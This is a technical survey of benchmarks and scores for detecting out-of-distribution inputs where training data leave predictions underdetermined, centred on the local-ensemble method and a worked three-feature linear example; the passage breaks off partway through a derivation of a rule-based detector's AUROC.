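# Benchmarks for detecting out-of-distribution inputs where training data give no supervision

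## What it means for a region of input space to lack supervision

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a trained model receives a kind of input that its training did not cover. The training data consist of examples that each pair an input, which is a list of features, with a correct answer, called the label or target. For a wine, the features might be its acidity, sugar and alcohol content, and the target a taster's score. Training adjusts the model's parameters (in a simple model, one weight per feature) to minimise the loss, which measures the gap between the model's outputs and the labels. The trained model then returns an answer for every input in the right format, including inputs about which the examples gave no information.

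An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not. Developers normally test a model on held-out ID examples, but a good result is evidence of similar performance only on other ID inputs. Munson observes in *Builtin vs. auxiliary detection of extrapolation risk* that this practice assumes future data will be similar to past data, an assumption that often fails in real applications.

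A region of input space, the set of all possible inputs, is unsupervised if the training data do not settle the prediction there. This is different from unsupervised learning, which is training without labels. Some OOD detectors are trained that way, and *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proves that they must fail when their learning objective shares no information with the labels of the in-distribution data. A region may be unsupervised even when the training labels are plentiful and correct, because several predictions for that region can still fit them.

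### Three meanings of extrapolation

A model that makes a prediction in a region without supervision is extrapolating. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) distinguishes three of the term's meanings.

A region of input space can lack supervision because it lies outside the support of the training data, the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. Ecologists, who fit a model of a species' habitat in one area and apply it in another, divide this case further. *Assessing climate niche similarity between persian fallow deer (Dama mesopotamica) areas* distinguishes univariate extrapolation, where a single variable leaves its training range, from combinational extrapolation, where every variable stays in range but the combination is new. *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub* applies the same division to plant populations,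 as type 1 and type 2 novelty. The distinction matters in practice because one of the tools that the deer study considered checks only the ranges of individual variables, so it cannot detect a new combination.

A statistician may instead mean that the prediction has high uncertainty. In frequentist terms, the prediction would change a lot with a different random training sample. In Bayesian terms, a wide range of answers remains plausible after the prior is updated on the data. Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019) use this sense in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, where they identify extrapolation by the variance of a prediction.

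Madras and colleagues take lack of supervision to mean underdetermination. A prediction is underdetermined when models of the same class that fit the training data equally well disagree on it. The answer a user receives then depends on something outside the problem statement, such as the random seed that sets a network's initial parameters.

### A worked example

In a simple example, two independent features, x1 and x2, are standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A third feature, x3 = (x1 + x2)/√2, is completely determined by the first two, and dividing by √2 gives it a standard deviation of 1 as well. The target is x1 + x2, without noise, and a linear model predicts it with a weighted sum of the three features.

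The weights (1, 1, 0) fit this training data perfectly, since they compute x1 + x2 directly. The weights (0, 0, √2), which compute the sum from the third feature alone, and (0.5, 0.5, 0.707), which use all three features, also fit perfectly. More generally, the weights (a, a, √2(1 − a)) fit perfectly for any number a. The table compares the three examples at an input that satisfies the dependence and at one that breaks it.

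| Weights | Prediction at (1, 1, 1.41) | Prediction at (1, 1, −0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, √2) | 2 | about −0.99 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) | 2 | about 0.5 |

Each value in the input (1, 1, −0.7) lies within one standard deviation of its mean, so each is ordinary under its marginal distribution, the distribution of one feature taken alone. But the input breaks the dependence between the features, because in training x1 = x2 = 1 always came with x3 = 1.41. As a result, the model's output at this input is 2.99a − 0.99, which can be any number.

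The training algorithm still settles on a value of a. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) if all weights start at zero, because that is the perfect fit with the smallest weights. If it started from (1, 0, 0), it would end at (0.75, 0.75, 0.354) and predict about 1.25. Nothing in the data favours either solution, and a million more ID examples would not help, since they would all obey the same relation. The answer should be 2 if x3 is a redundant gauge that is now broken and −0.99 if x3 drives the target, but knowing which is true requires information from outside the dataset.

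Small changes to the example show that the three meanings can occur separately. If x1 and x2 never exceeded 3 in size during training, the input (10, 10, 14.14) lies far outside the support, yet every linear model that fits the training data perfectly predicts 20, so the prediction is fully determined within that class. Models that allow curves could fit the same data and disagree at this input. Underdetermination therefore depends on the model class, while whether an input lies outside the support does not. If we now drop x3, add heavy noise to the target and train on only ten examples, ordinary least squares has a single best fit, so no seed or starting point can change the prediction. Statistical uncertainty is still high despite there being no underdetermination, because another ten examples might have given quite different weights.

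Madras and colleagues point out that an exact Bayesian or frequentist calculation would in principle include underdetermination as one component of uncertainty. The usual approximations fail to include it because they divide by the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move, and this curvature is close to zero along an underdetermined direction. In the example it is exactly zero, because adding any multiple of (1, 1, −√2) to the weights leaves the training loss unchanged. The local-ensemble score that Madras and colleagues propose measures how much a prediction changes under parameter shifts that barely affect the training loss.

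The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the training inputs, is a popular geometric stand-in for the support. Lying outside it is a poor warning sign, because image classifiers work well on inputs that do. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines extrapolation as lying outside the hull and finds that practically every new input does so above about 100 dimensions. The paper cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, which shows that a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d training examples, or some 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. Even in just 30 dimensions of a trained network's internal representation, at most about 14% of test images fell inside the hull.

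Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this. He finds that most test inputs fall inside the hull in the last hidden layer, the representation that feeds a network's output. He also finds that closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better than hull membership does. On either account, hull membership is a poor guide to whether the model will get an input right.

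### Underspecification

The three-feature example is a small case of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a machine-learning pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out ID data. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The example is such a system, with two conditions on three weights.

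They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure, in which the training data contain a misleading shortcut that any top-scoring model has to use. Identically trained copies of a model should then all show the same defect. Under underspecification, the copies fail in different ways, or only some of them fail.

One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a simulated epidemic. Early case counts determine only the growth rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of ten days gives the same early growth as 0.7 with two days, but pairs that match in this way can lead to predicted peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. Their genetics example is closer to the three-feature example. Many genetic variants are nearly collinear, meaning that where one occurs its neighbour usually does too, so a risk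 score can use either. They built 1,000 risk scores for eye pressure that differed in which variant represented each cluster. The scores performed about equally on British test data but varied far more on a "non-British" population, and a score's rank in one group barely predicted its rank in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135).

The same thing happens in neural networks, where no one chooses the features. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, yet two copies disagreed on an average of 16.0% of those images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 50.9%, compared with 24.5% for ImageNet images of the same classes. Disagreement therefore rises sharply away from the training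 distribution but also occurs within it, which is another way underdetermination differs from leaving the support.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives an intuitive example. If the training photographs show cars in cities and birds in nature, a classifier can succeed by recognising either the object or the background. The two strategies give different answers for a bird in a street scene. Both score equally well on ID data, so ID accuracy cannot show which strategy a model has learned, and it cannot identify the better model without further assumptions.

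Much of this literature uses the term "Rashomon effect", which the statistician Leo Breiman took in 2001 from Kurosawa's film of conflicting testimonies. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) finds the underlying observation, that many models fit about equally well, in statistical and econometric writing of the 1980s. The related term "predictive multiplicity" describes equally good models that give different predictions for some inputs. Teney and colleagues note that authors normally apply it to in-distribution inputs, whereas underspecification also concerns behaviour outside the training distribution.

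A lack of supervision is less worrying when the distribution of inputs shifts only slightly. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that models that were near-optimal before such a shift stay near-optimal after it, within a somewhat looser tolerance. This result concerns average performance, so the models can still disagree wildly on a rare input like (1, 1, −0.7).

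### Blind spots, found and built

In these tests, a blind spot is a region of input space where a particular model's training data gave no supervision, usually one that researchers created on purpose so that they know where it is. Madras and colleagues use the term this way, but elsewhere it often means something else. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blindspot as a coherent group of images, such as zebras with people, on which a classifier performs significantly worse than on the rest. This definition is based on the classifier's errors, regardless of whether the training data determined the correct answer.

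Their own experiments show how far the two senses can diverge. They generated images of simple shapes and trained networks to tell whether a square was present. To create a blindspot, they mislabelled every training image in a chosen group, such as all images with both a square and a circle. The network then learned the wrong answer for that group. The labels determined its predictions there, so a systematic error does not prove that supervision was missing. The researchers also tried leaving the group out of training. This did not produce the intended blindspot in any of 50 configurations. The networks did not do significantly worse on the images they had never seen, which shows that withholding examples does not guarantee errors.

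*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses the term in another way, to measure how much of the deployment distribution falls in regions where training data are sparse. This measure describes a whole deployment and does not classify individual inputs.

Real datasets rarely come with labelled blind spots in the sense used here. Held-out test data come from the training distribution and so respect every dependence that held in it. When an unusual input arrives in use, there is no record of whether the training data determined its answer. Finding out would mean training many models and comparing them, and even agreement would be weak evidence, because retraining with new seeds explores only some of the equally good models. Plumb and colleagues had a similar problem with systematic errors: nobody can realistically list all the coherent groups in a real dataset, so an evaluator cannot tell what a method has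 missed or which of its alarms were false. Researchers therefore want to construct blind spots deliberately. If they impose a dependence on the training data and then break it in chosen test inputs, they know which inputs a detector should flag.

### Two measures of detection

A detector gives each input an extrapolation score, which is meant to be higher when the model is extrapolating. Once every test input is labelled ID or OOD, two measures summarise how well the scores separate the two groups.

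AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which Madras and colleagues report as AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input. It does not require choosing a threshold. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score ID inputs higher than OOD inputs.

An alarm needs a threshold, and TPR at 5% FPR (the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%) is measured at one. The evaluator sets the threshold so that 5% of in-distribution inputs raise a false alarm, then measures the share of out-of-distribution inputs that score above it. A detector that assigned scores at random would catch 5% of out-of-distribution inputs.

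Two detectors can have the same AUROC but catch very different shares of OOD inputs at a fixed false-alarm rate. Suppose one detector scores half of the OOD inputs above every ID input and cannot tell the other half from ID inputs, while another gives OOD inputs scores distributed like the top half of ID scores. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the first catches about 52% of OOD inputs and the second only 10%. Neither measure accounts for how common OOD inputs are in deployment, which strongly affects the share of alarms that are genuine.

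## What the detectors measure

AUROC and TPR at 5% FPR can compare any two extrapolation scores, however they are calculated. The scores in use measure four different properties: how far the input is from the training data, how hard it is to reconstruct, how uncertain the model's output is, and how much equally good models disagree about the input. Only the last of these is underdetermination itself, and the other three are proxies that may or may not coincide with it.

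Three inputs from the three-feature example show where the scores differ. The first, (1, 1, 1.41), is ordinary. The second, (1, 1, −0.7), breaks the dependence between the features. The third, (10, 10, 14.14), lies far outside the training range, but linear models that fit the training data agree on its prediction.

### Distance from the training data

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a test input x to the closest training input:

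s(x) = minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖

Many detectors use the distance to the k-th closest training input instead, so that one stray example cannot make the inputs near it seem in-distribution. Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what an image shows, so detectors for image classifiers usually compare representations φ(x), the activations of a late hidden layer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) rescales each representation to length 1, z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and uses the score ‖z − z_(k)‖, where z_(k) is the k-th closest training representation. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the same score and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the reference inputs, such as 5%, scores above it.

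The Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of how much the training data vary along it. In the version for classifiers that Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, each class c has a mean representation μ_c, all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, and the score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

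s(x) = min_c √[(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)]

The two scores respond very differently to a broken dependence. In the three-feature example, the training inputs all lie in a plane, and (1, 1, −0.7) is 1.5 away from it, so no training input can be closer than that. With only three features and plenty of data, a nearest-neighbour detector would detect the break. But if the dataset had twenty more independent features and 1,000 examples, an ordinary input would be roughly 4 away from its nearest neighbour. Squared distances add, so the break would raise this to about √(16 + 2.2) ≈ 4.3, an increase smaller than the normal variation between ordinary inputs. The break would still stand out in the Mahalanobis distance. If x3 carried a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, its value at the broken input would be 21 standard deviations from the expected 1.41.

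The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* avoids the score because the representations of a deep network may not satisfy this assumption, and Yahiaoui and colleagues cite evaluations in which the score fails to separate some OOD inputs. The nearest-neighbour score does not need this assumption, but the detector has to store and search training representations.

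The local outlier factor compares densities, since a gap that is unremarkable in a sparse part of the data may be suspicious in a crowded one. Let N(x) be the k nearest training inputs to x, and d_k(o) the distance from a training input o to its own k-th neighbour. The local density ρ(x) is the inverse of the average of max(d_k(o), ‖x − o‖) over the neighbours o in N(x). The score is the average density around the neighbours divided by the density around x:

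LOF(x) = mean of ρ(o)/ρ(x) over o in N(x)

A value near 1 means the area around the input is about as dense as the areas around its neighbours. A value of 2 means it is half as dense.

None of these distances depends on which predictions the training data determine. If x1 and x2 never exceeded 3 in training, the input (10, 10, 14.14) is at least 14 away from every training input, and all of these distances would flag it, even though the training data determine a linear model's prediction there.

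### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network in two parts: an encoder e compresses the input into a short code, and a decoder d tries to rebuild the input from that code. The score is the error of the rebuilt input:

s(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖

Training minimises this error on the training inputs, so inputs with unfamiliar patterns tend to have larger errors. In the three-feature example, a linear autoencoder with a code of two numbers can rebuild every training input exactly, because two numbers can locate any point in a plane. It replaces (1, 1, −0.7) with the nearest point of the plane, an error of 1.5, and rebuilds (10, 10, 14.14) with no error.

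In this example, the reconstruction error is high where the prediction is underdetermined, but the autoencoder uses neither the target nor the predictive model. If the predictive model took only x1 and x2 as inputs, it would predict 2 at (1, 1, −0.7) for every seed, and the autoencoder would still flag the input. A flexible autoencoder may also fail to flag inputs unlike any it trained on, because it can learn to reconstruct them well.

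### Confidence of the output

A classifier turns its raw outputs, the logits z_c, into probabilities p_c = exp(z_c)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), a step known as softmax. The maximum softmax probability gives the cheapest score of all, under the name MaxProb or MSP:

s(x) = 1 − max_c p_c(x)

Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, object that this score relies on predictions made far from the training data, so it depends on the network extrapolating well. They add that it does not extend to regression, where the network outputs a number with no probability attached.

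The three-feature example shows the problem if we treat the model's output as a two-class logit. At (1, 1, −0.7), the weights (1, 1, 0) give a logit of 2, or a probability of 0.88 for one class. The weights (0, 0, √2) give −0.99, or a probability of 0.73 for the other class. Each model's confidence is fairly high, and the first model's is exactly the same as at the ordinary input (1, 1, 1.41). We can see that the prediction is uncertain only by comparing the models, which predict different classes.

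### Disagreement between models

The direct way to compare them is to train M models on the same data with different random seeds and take the standard deviation of their predictions:

s(x) = √[(1/M) Σₘ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²]

where f̄(x) is their average. This trained ensemble multiplies the cost of training and prediction by M.

A Gaussian process averages over infinitely many functions without training any of them separately. Its user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which is the assumed covariance between the function's values at two inputs. Conditioning on the training examples then leaves a variance at x of

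s(x)² = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x

where k_x lists the kernel values between x and each training input, K holds the values between pairs of training inputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the targets.

The kernel determines what a Gaussian process detector measures. The kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′ describes linear models with random weights. As the noise goes to zero, it gives a standard deviation of 1.5 at the broken input and 0 at the other two, so it measures underdetermination among linear models. Another common kind of kernel falls to zero as two inputs move apart. With that kernel, k_x goes to zero at (10, 10, 14.14), the variance returns to its starting value, and the Gaussian process behaves like a distance detector.

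### The local-ensemble score

In 2019 Madras and colleagues proposed a way to estimate disagreement from a single trained model (presented at ICLR 2020). They start from the training loss L(θ) at the trained parameters θ*. If θ* is a minimum, the loss has zero slope there, so a small parameter change Δ raises it by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

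The eigenvectors ξ₁, …, ξ_p of H are perpendicular directions in parameter space, where p is the number of parameters, and the eigenvalue λⱼ is the curvature along ξⱼ. A step of length t along ξⱼ changes the loss by about ½λⱼt². If λⱼ is close to zero, the direction is flat, and a small step along it barely changes the training loss. Madras and colleagues sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, treat every direction after the m-th as flat, and use the flat eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix U. The local ensemble is the set of models within small steps of θ* along these flat directions.

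Whether those models disagree about an input x depends on the prediction gradient g, which lists how fast the prediction at x changes with each parameter. To first order, a change Δ moves the prediction by gᵀΔ. The extrapolation score is the length of the part of g that lies in the flat directions:

E(x) = ‖Uᵀg‖ = √[Σ (ξⱼᵀg)² over j > m]

Madras and colleagues prove that this is proportional to a standard deviation. The argument has three steps:

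1. Take a random parameter change with mean zero and covariance εI, meaning equal variance ε in every direction, and keep only its flat part by multiplying it by UUᵀ.
2. The result Δ has covariance εUUᵀ, because applying a projection twice has the same effect as applying it once.
3. The change in the prediction, gᵀΔ, therefore has variance gᵀ(εUUᵀ)g = ε‖Uᵀg‖², and its standard deviation is √ε times E(x).

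The factor √ε is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by E(x) ranks them by how much the linearised predictions vary across the local ensemble.

All of this is exact for the linear model in the three-feature example. If the loss is the average of half the squared error, H is the covariance matrix of the features. Its eigenvalues are 2 along (1, 1, √2)/2, 1 along (1, −1, 0)/√2 and 0 along (1, 1, −√2)/2, so the last is the only flat direction. The gradient of a weighted sum with respect to its weights is the input itself. The score is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.7√2)/2 ≈ 1.5 at (1, 1, −0.7) and (1 + 1 − 2)/2 = 0 at (1, 1, √2). The input (10, 10, 10√2) also scores 0.

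For a classifier, the score can be computed from the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the prediction. The true label of a test input is unknown, so Madras and colleagues compute a score for every possible label and keep the smallest. In a two-class problem with the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss gradient is (p − y) times the gradient of the logit, where y is the label, 0 or 1, and p is the predicted probability of class 1. The smallest score then equals the MaxProb score multiplied by the local-ensemble score of the logit. An input that the classifier labels very confidently therefore gets a low score, even if a step along a flat direction could reverse the prediction. Madras and colleagues note that the loss-gradient scores tracked MaxProb closely in their experiments.

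### Methods that invert the Hessian

Older methods use the same ingredients with different weights. The Laplace approximation treats the loss as the negative logarithm of a Bayesian posterior and fits a Gaussian to it around θ*, which gives a predictive variance of

gᵀH⁻¹g = Σⱼ (ξⱼᵀg)²/λⱼ

Resampling Under Uncertainty, a frequentist method, estimates how the parameters would change if one resampled the training data, and it also needs H⁻¹. Both methods work well when the data determine all the parameters. When there is a flat direction, the Hessian is ill-conditioned, meaning its largest eigenvalue is far larger than its smallest, and the sum consists almost entirely of the terms with the least reliable eigenvalues. If a true eigenvalue of 0.001 is estimated as 0.0001, its term grows tenfold. If the estimate is slightly negative, the variance may be negative too.

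Madras and colleagues argue that an ill-conditioned Hessian is the sign of underdetermination as well as a numerical problem. Their score uses only the flat directions and drops the weights 1/λⱼ.

The usual fix is to add a constant α > 0 to every eigenvalue. In Bayesian terms, α is the precision of the prior. This makes the variance finite, but the result combines underdetermination with ordinary statistical uncertainty. In the three-feature example with α = 1 and the loss summed over n examples, the eigenvalues become 2n + 1, n + 1 and 1. The table compares the resulting standard deviations with scores from the other families.

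| Score | (1, 1, 1.41) | (1, 1, −0.7) | (10, 10, 14.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance, dense training data | about 0 | at least 1.5 | at least 14 |
| Linear autoencoder error | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Inverse Hessian with α = 1, 100 examples | 0.14 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Inverse Hessian with α = 1, 10,000 examples | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| Local ensemble | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

With 100 examples, the repaired method scores the far input almost as high as the broken input. As the dataset grows, the uncertainty about the far input shrinks while the uncertainty about the broken input stays the same, so the method's scores approach the local-ensemble scores. Which behaviour is better depends on whether a user wants a warning about all uncertainty or only about the part that more data of the same kind cannot remove.

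### Choosing m and finding the directions

The local-ensemble score is simple, but it depends on a hard cut-off, m, which should be 2 in the example. With m = 1, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 would count as flat even though the data determine the weights along it, and the ordinary input (1, −1, 0) would score 1.4, nearly as much as the broken input. With m = 3, no flat direction would remain and every input would score 0.

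Neural networks rarely have such a clean break between steep and flat directions. Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), measured the curvature of several trained networks and found that the eigenvalues decay roughly exponentially, so the cutoff for treating an eigenvalue as zero is partly a choice. Madras and colleagues recommend the smallest m beyond which the training loss is relatively flat, but leave a test for finding this value to future work. In a toy regression with a 22-parameter network, removing two eigenvectors was enough for an AUROC above 0.9, and removing ten worked best.

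The Hessian's size is the other difficulty. One of their image classifiers has 1.37 million parameters, so its Hessian, H, has about 1.9 trillion entries. They avoid writing it out by using the Lanczos iteration, an algorithm from 1950 that needs only the product of H with a vector, which takes a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient. The iteration starts from a random vector of length 1. At each step it multiplies the latest vector by H, removes the components along the earlier vectors and rescales the rest to length 1. Repeated multiplication by H turns the vectors towards the directions of high curvature, so after m steps they span a good approximation to the m steepest eigenvectors.

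Those are the directions to discard, but this is all the score requires. If the columns of V are the steep eigenvectors, the flat part of the gradient is whatever remains after subtracting the steep part:

E(x) = ‖g − VVᵀg‖

The detector computes V once and reuses it for every test input, whereas inverse-Hessian methods must solve a new problem for each one. A researcher who has found 3,000 eigenvectors can try any smaller m with almost no extra computation.

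Rounding errors gradually stop the vectors from being perpendicular during the iteration. Madras and colleagues therefore correct each new vector twice against all the earlier ones, which requires keeping them all in memory. For 3,000 vectors of 1.37 million numbers each, that takes about 16 gigabytes in single precision. They say that memory is the method's main constraint, that it influenced their choice of m, and that a larger m would have improved some results.

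### Agreement with trained ensembles

The proof concerns small random steps around one model, while the models in a trained ensemble each start from different random weights. The two are equivalent in the three-feature example because gradient descent never moves the weights along the flat direction, so each trained model keeps the flat component of its starting weights. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, predictions at the broken input will vary between seeds around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. The ensemble ranks the inputs correctly but greatly understates the uncertainty, since the training data are compatible with any prediction at the broken input.

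In neural networks, the flat directions change during training, so the agreement has to be tested by experiment. Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks with different seeds on each of four tabular datasets. For every test input, they compared the average local-ensemble score across the 20 networks with the standard deviation of their predictions.

| Dataset | Quantity predicted | Correlation |
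|---|---|---|
| Boston | house prices | 0.76 |
| Diabetes | progression of the disease | 0.50 |
| Abalone | age of the shellfish | 0.76 |
| Wine | taster's quality score | 0.87 |

The ensembles for Diabetes varied about ten times as much as the others, which Madras and colleagues attribute to much noisier data. With a correlation of 0.50, a straight-line fit to the scores accounts for only a quarter of the variation in disagreement.

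The comparison also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Averaging over 20 networks smooths out errors that a user with a single network would face, and the test inputs came from the same datasets as the training data, so the correlations are not direct evidence about OOD inputs. Separately trained networks may also settle in distant minima of the loss that no small step from θ* can reach. For this reason, Madras and colleagues accept that local ensembles cannot fully replace trained ones.

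Large steps along a flat direction can raise the training loss, because the region of low loss is curved. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) studies this problem in networks sampled from a Laplace approximation, which often fit the training data badly. The problem appears only in networks with more parameters than the data can determine, and adding training data reduces it by leaving fewer flat directions. The local-ensemble score avoids the problem by using linearised predictions, but linearisation also limits it to describing the immediate neighbourhood of the trained model.

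### Flatness-based detectors since 2020

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources the calculation needs. In their *Sketched Lanczos* method, Miani and colleagues compress each Lanczos vector with a random projection, called a sketch, that approximately preserves lengths and angles. They prove that making the compressed vectors perpendicular gives nearly the same result as using the full ones. The memory for m directions then grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters. They also replace the Hessian with the closely related generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses.

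They tested the methods with enough memory for only three numbers per model parameter, which limits an ordinary local ensemble to about three eigenvectors. For a network trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), with handwritten digits (MNIST) as the OOD inputs, the sketched score reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary version and 0.92 for a trained ensemble. For a smaller network trained on the digits, with clothing as the OOD inputs, the two flatness scores reached only 0.26 and 0.27, while the trained ensemble reached 0.94. Both flatness scores were usually higher for the familiar digits than for the clothes. Compression did not fix this. The proof guarantees only a match with variation in the local ensemble, which need not be larger on OOD inputs.

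*Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) uses a different method to find the flat directions, which are parameter changes that leave all training predictions unchanged. The algorithm starts with a random parameter change and removes whatever would affect predictions on the first training batch, then the second, and so on, repeating the cycle until what remains affects none of them. The paper applies this method to vision transformers with 28 million parameters.

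Miani's thesis also gives a Bayesian interpretation of the local-ensemble score. It proves that if the network is linear in its parameters, the prior is Gaussian and the labels have no noise, the exact posterior keeps the prior's full spread along the flat directions and has none along the others. With equal prior variance in every direction, the predictive variance is then proportional to E(x)². This model is equivalent to the Gaussian process above with g(x)·g(x′) as its kernel. The thesis acknowledges that the assumptions are extreme, but they show that the score ignores label noise and any curvature in how predictions depend on the parameters.

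Not every detector that refers to flatness measures underdetermination. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute the curvature of a loss on the test inputs themselves. For a classifier trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue was about 203 on ID images, 1,228 on OOD images of similar objects and 3,417 on more remote ones such as house numbers and textures. Their detector, FOLD, replaces this costly calculation with the curvature of log Σ exp(z_c) with respect to the last hidden layer, after partly removing differences in the layer's overall magnitude. The score is the trace of that curvature matrix, which works out as

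s(x) = Σ_c p_c‖w_c‖² − ‖Σ_c p_c w_c‖²

where w_c is the vector of weights that produces the logit of class c. This is the variance of the weight vectors under the predicted probabilities. It is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on one class, and it grows when the probability is spread over classes with very different weights. FOLD is thus a refined measure of whether the output is unsure. It never uses the Hessian of the training loss, and a model that is confidently wrong in an unsupervised region can receive a low score.

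Across four image benchmarks, Park and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.872 for FOLD, 0.862 for the nearest-neighbour score, 0.844 for MaxProb and 0.725 for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis result ranges from 0.879 on CIFAR-10 to 0.658 on CIFAR-100. The OOD images in these benchmarks show kinds of object the classifier never learned, so the ranking may not hold for inputs that only break a dependence.

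### Distance-based detectors in 2026

Distance-based detection has moved towards more compact summaries of the training data. Yahiaoui and colleagues divide each class's training examples into clusters and record the minimum and maximum of every monitored activation in each cluster. These ranges form a box. For a new input, the detector counts the activations that fall outside their ranges in each box of the predicted class, and the lowest count is the score. It stores only the boxes, not the training representations.

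Yahiaoui and colleagues found that how well a distance detects OOD inputs depends on the layers used to compute it. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, monitoring three earlier layers as well as the last hidden layer raised the AUROC on remote OOD images from 0.835 to 0.900, but lowered it on similar-looking ones from 0.796 to 0.771. They explain that early layers respond to edges and textures, which similar-looking images share with the training data.

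A box can also miss inputs that violate a dependence between features, because it checks each coordinate separately. In the three-feature example, one box around all the training inputs would contain (1, 1, −0.7), since every value is within its range. Boxes around small clusters would exclude it, because x3 is always close to 1.41 in training inputs where x1 and x2 are close to 1.

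## Blind spots made by adding dependent features

Evaluators rarely know of an exact dependence between the features of a real dataset, but they can easily add one. Madras and colleagues do this in the "simulated features" test from their 2019 paper on the local-ensemble score, which they later revised under the title *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles*. They compute new features from existing ones, train a model on the enlarged dataset, and then replace the new features' values in some of the test inputs.

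### The recipe

1. Standardise every original feature with the mean and standard deviation of the training set.
2. Set aside a random 30% of the rows as the OOD pool. The other rows supply the training set, the validation set and the ID test inputs.
3. Pick two features i and j at random, and draw β uniformly between 0 and 1.
4. In every row, compute βx[i] + (1 − β)x[j]. Standardise the result with its training mean and standard deviation, and append it as a new feature.
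5. For a noisy version, add an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to the new feature in each row.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each further feature.
7. Train the model.
8. In the OOD pool, replace the value of each added feature with a draw from that feature's marginal distribution.
9. Compute the extrapolation scores of 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs, and from these the AUROC.

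Madras and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 and 100 units to minimize mean squared error, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They do not specify how they draw from the marginal distribution in step 8. The simplest way is to shuffle the added column among the rows, which keeps its values but separates each value from the two features it was computed from. If there are several added columns, each needs its own shuffle, because shuffling them together would preserve any relation among them, such as the one between two features computed from the same pair.

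With β = 0.5 and independent x[i] and x[j], the recipe produces the three-feature example, in which x3 = (x1 + x2)/√2. A β close to 0 or 1 makes the new feature almost a copy of one of the originals. In every case, the altered inputs contain only ordinary values.

The benchmark's difficulty depends on the number of added features and the noise level σ. Each added feature creates another relation that OOD inputs break, so more features make detection easier. Noise makes detection harder because ID inputs then violate these relations slightly too. Madras and colleagues set σ to 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Each added feature has a standard deviation of 1 before the noise, so σ = 0.5 means noise half as large as the signal.

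### How hard the task is when the rule is known

An AUROC of 0.8 on this benchmark could be a poor result or close to the best possible, depending on σ. A useful reference is a rule-based detector that is given i, j and β and measures how far each input departs from the relation. The following calculation of its AUROC is not taken from a published source.

Let z be the value the rule predicts for the added feature, a its actual value in the input, and r = a − z the violation. The calculation assumes that z is Gaussian with variance 1, that the noise is Gaussian and independent of everything else, and that the replacement value in an OOD input is independent of the input's other features.

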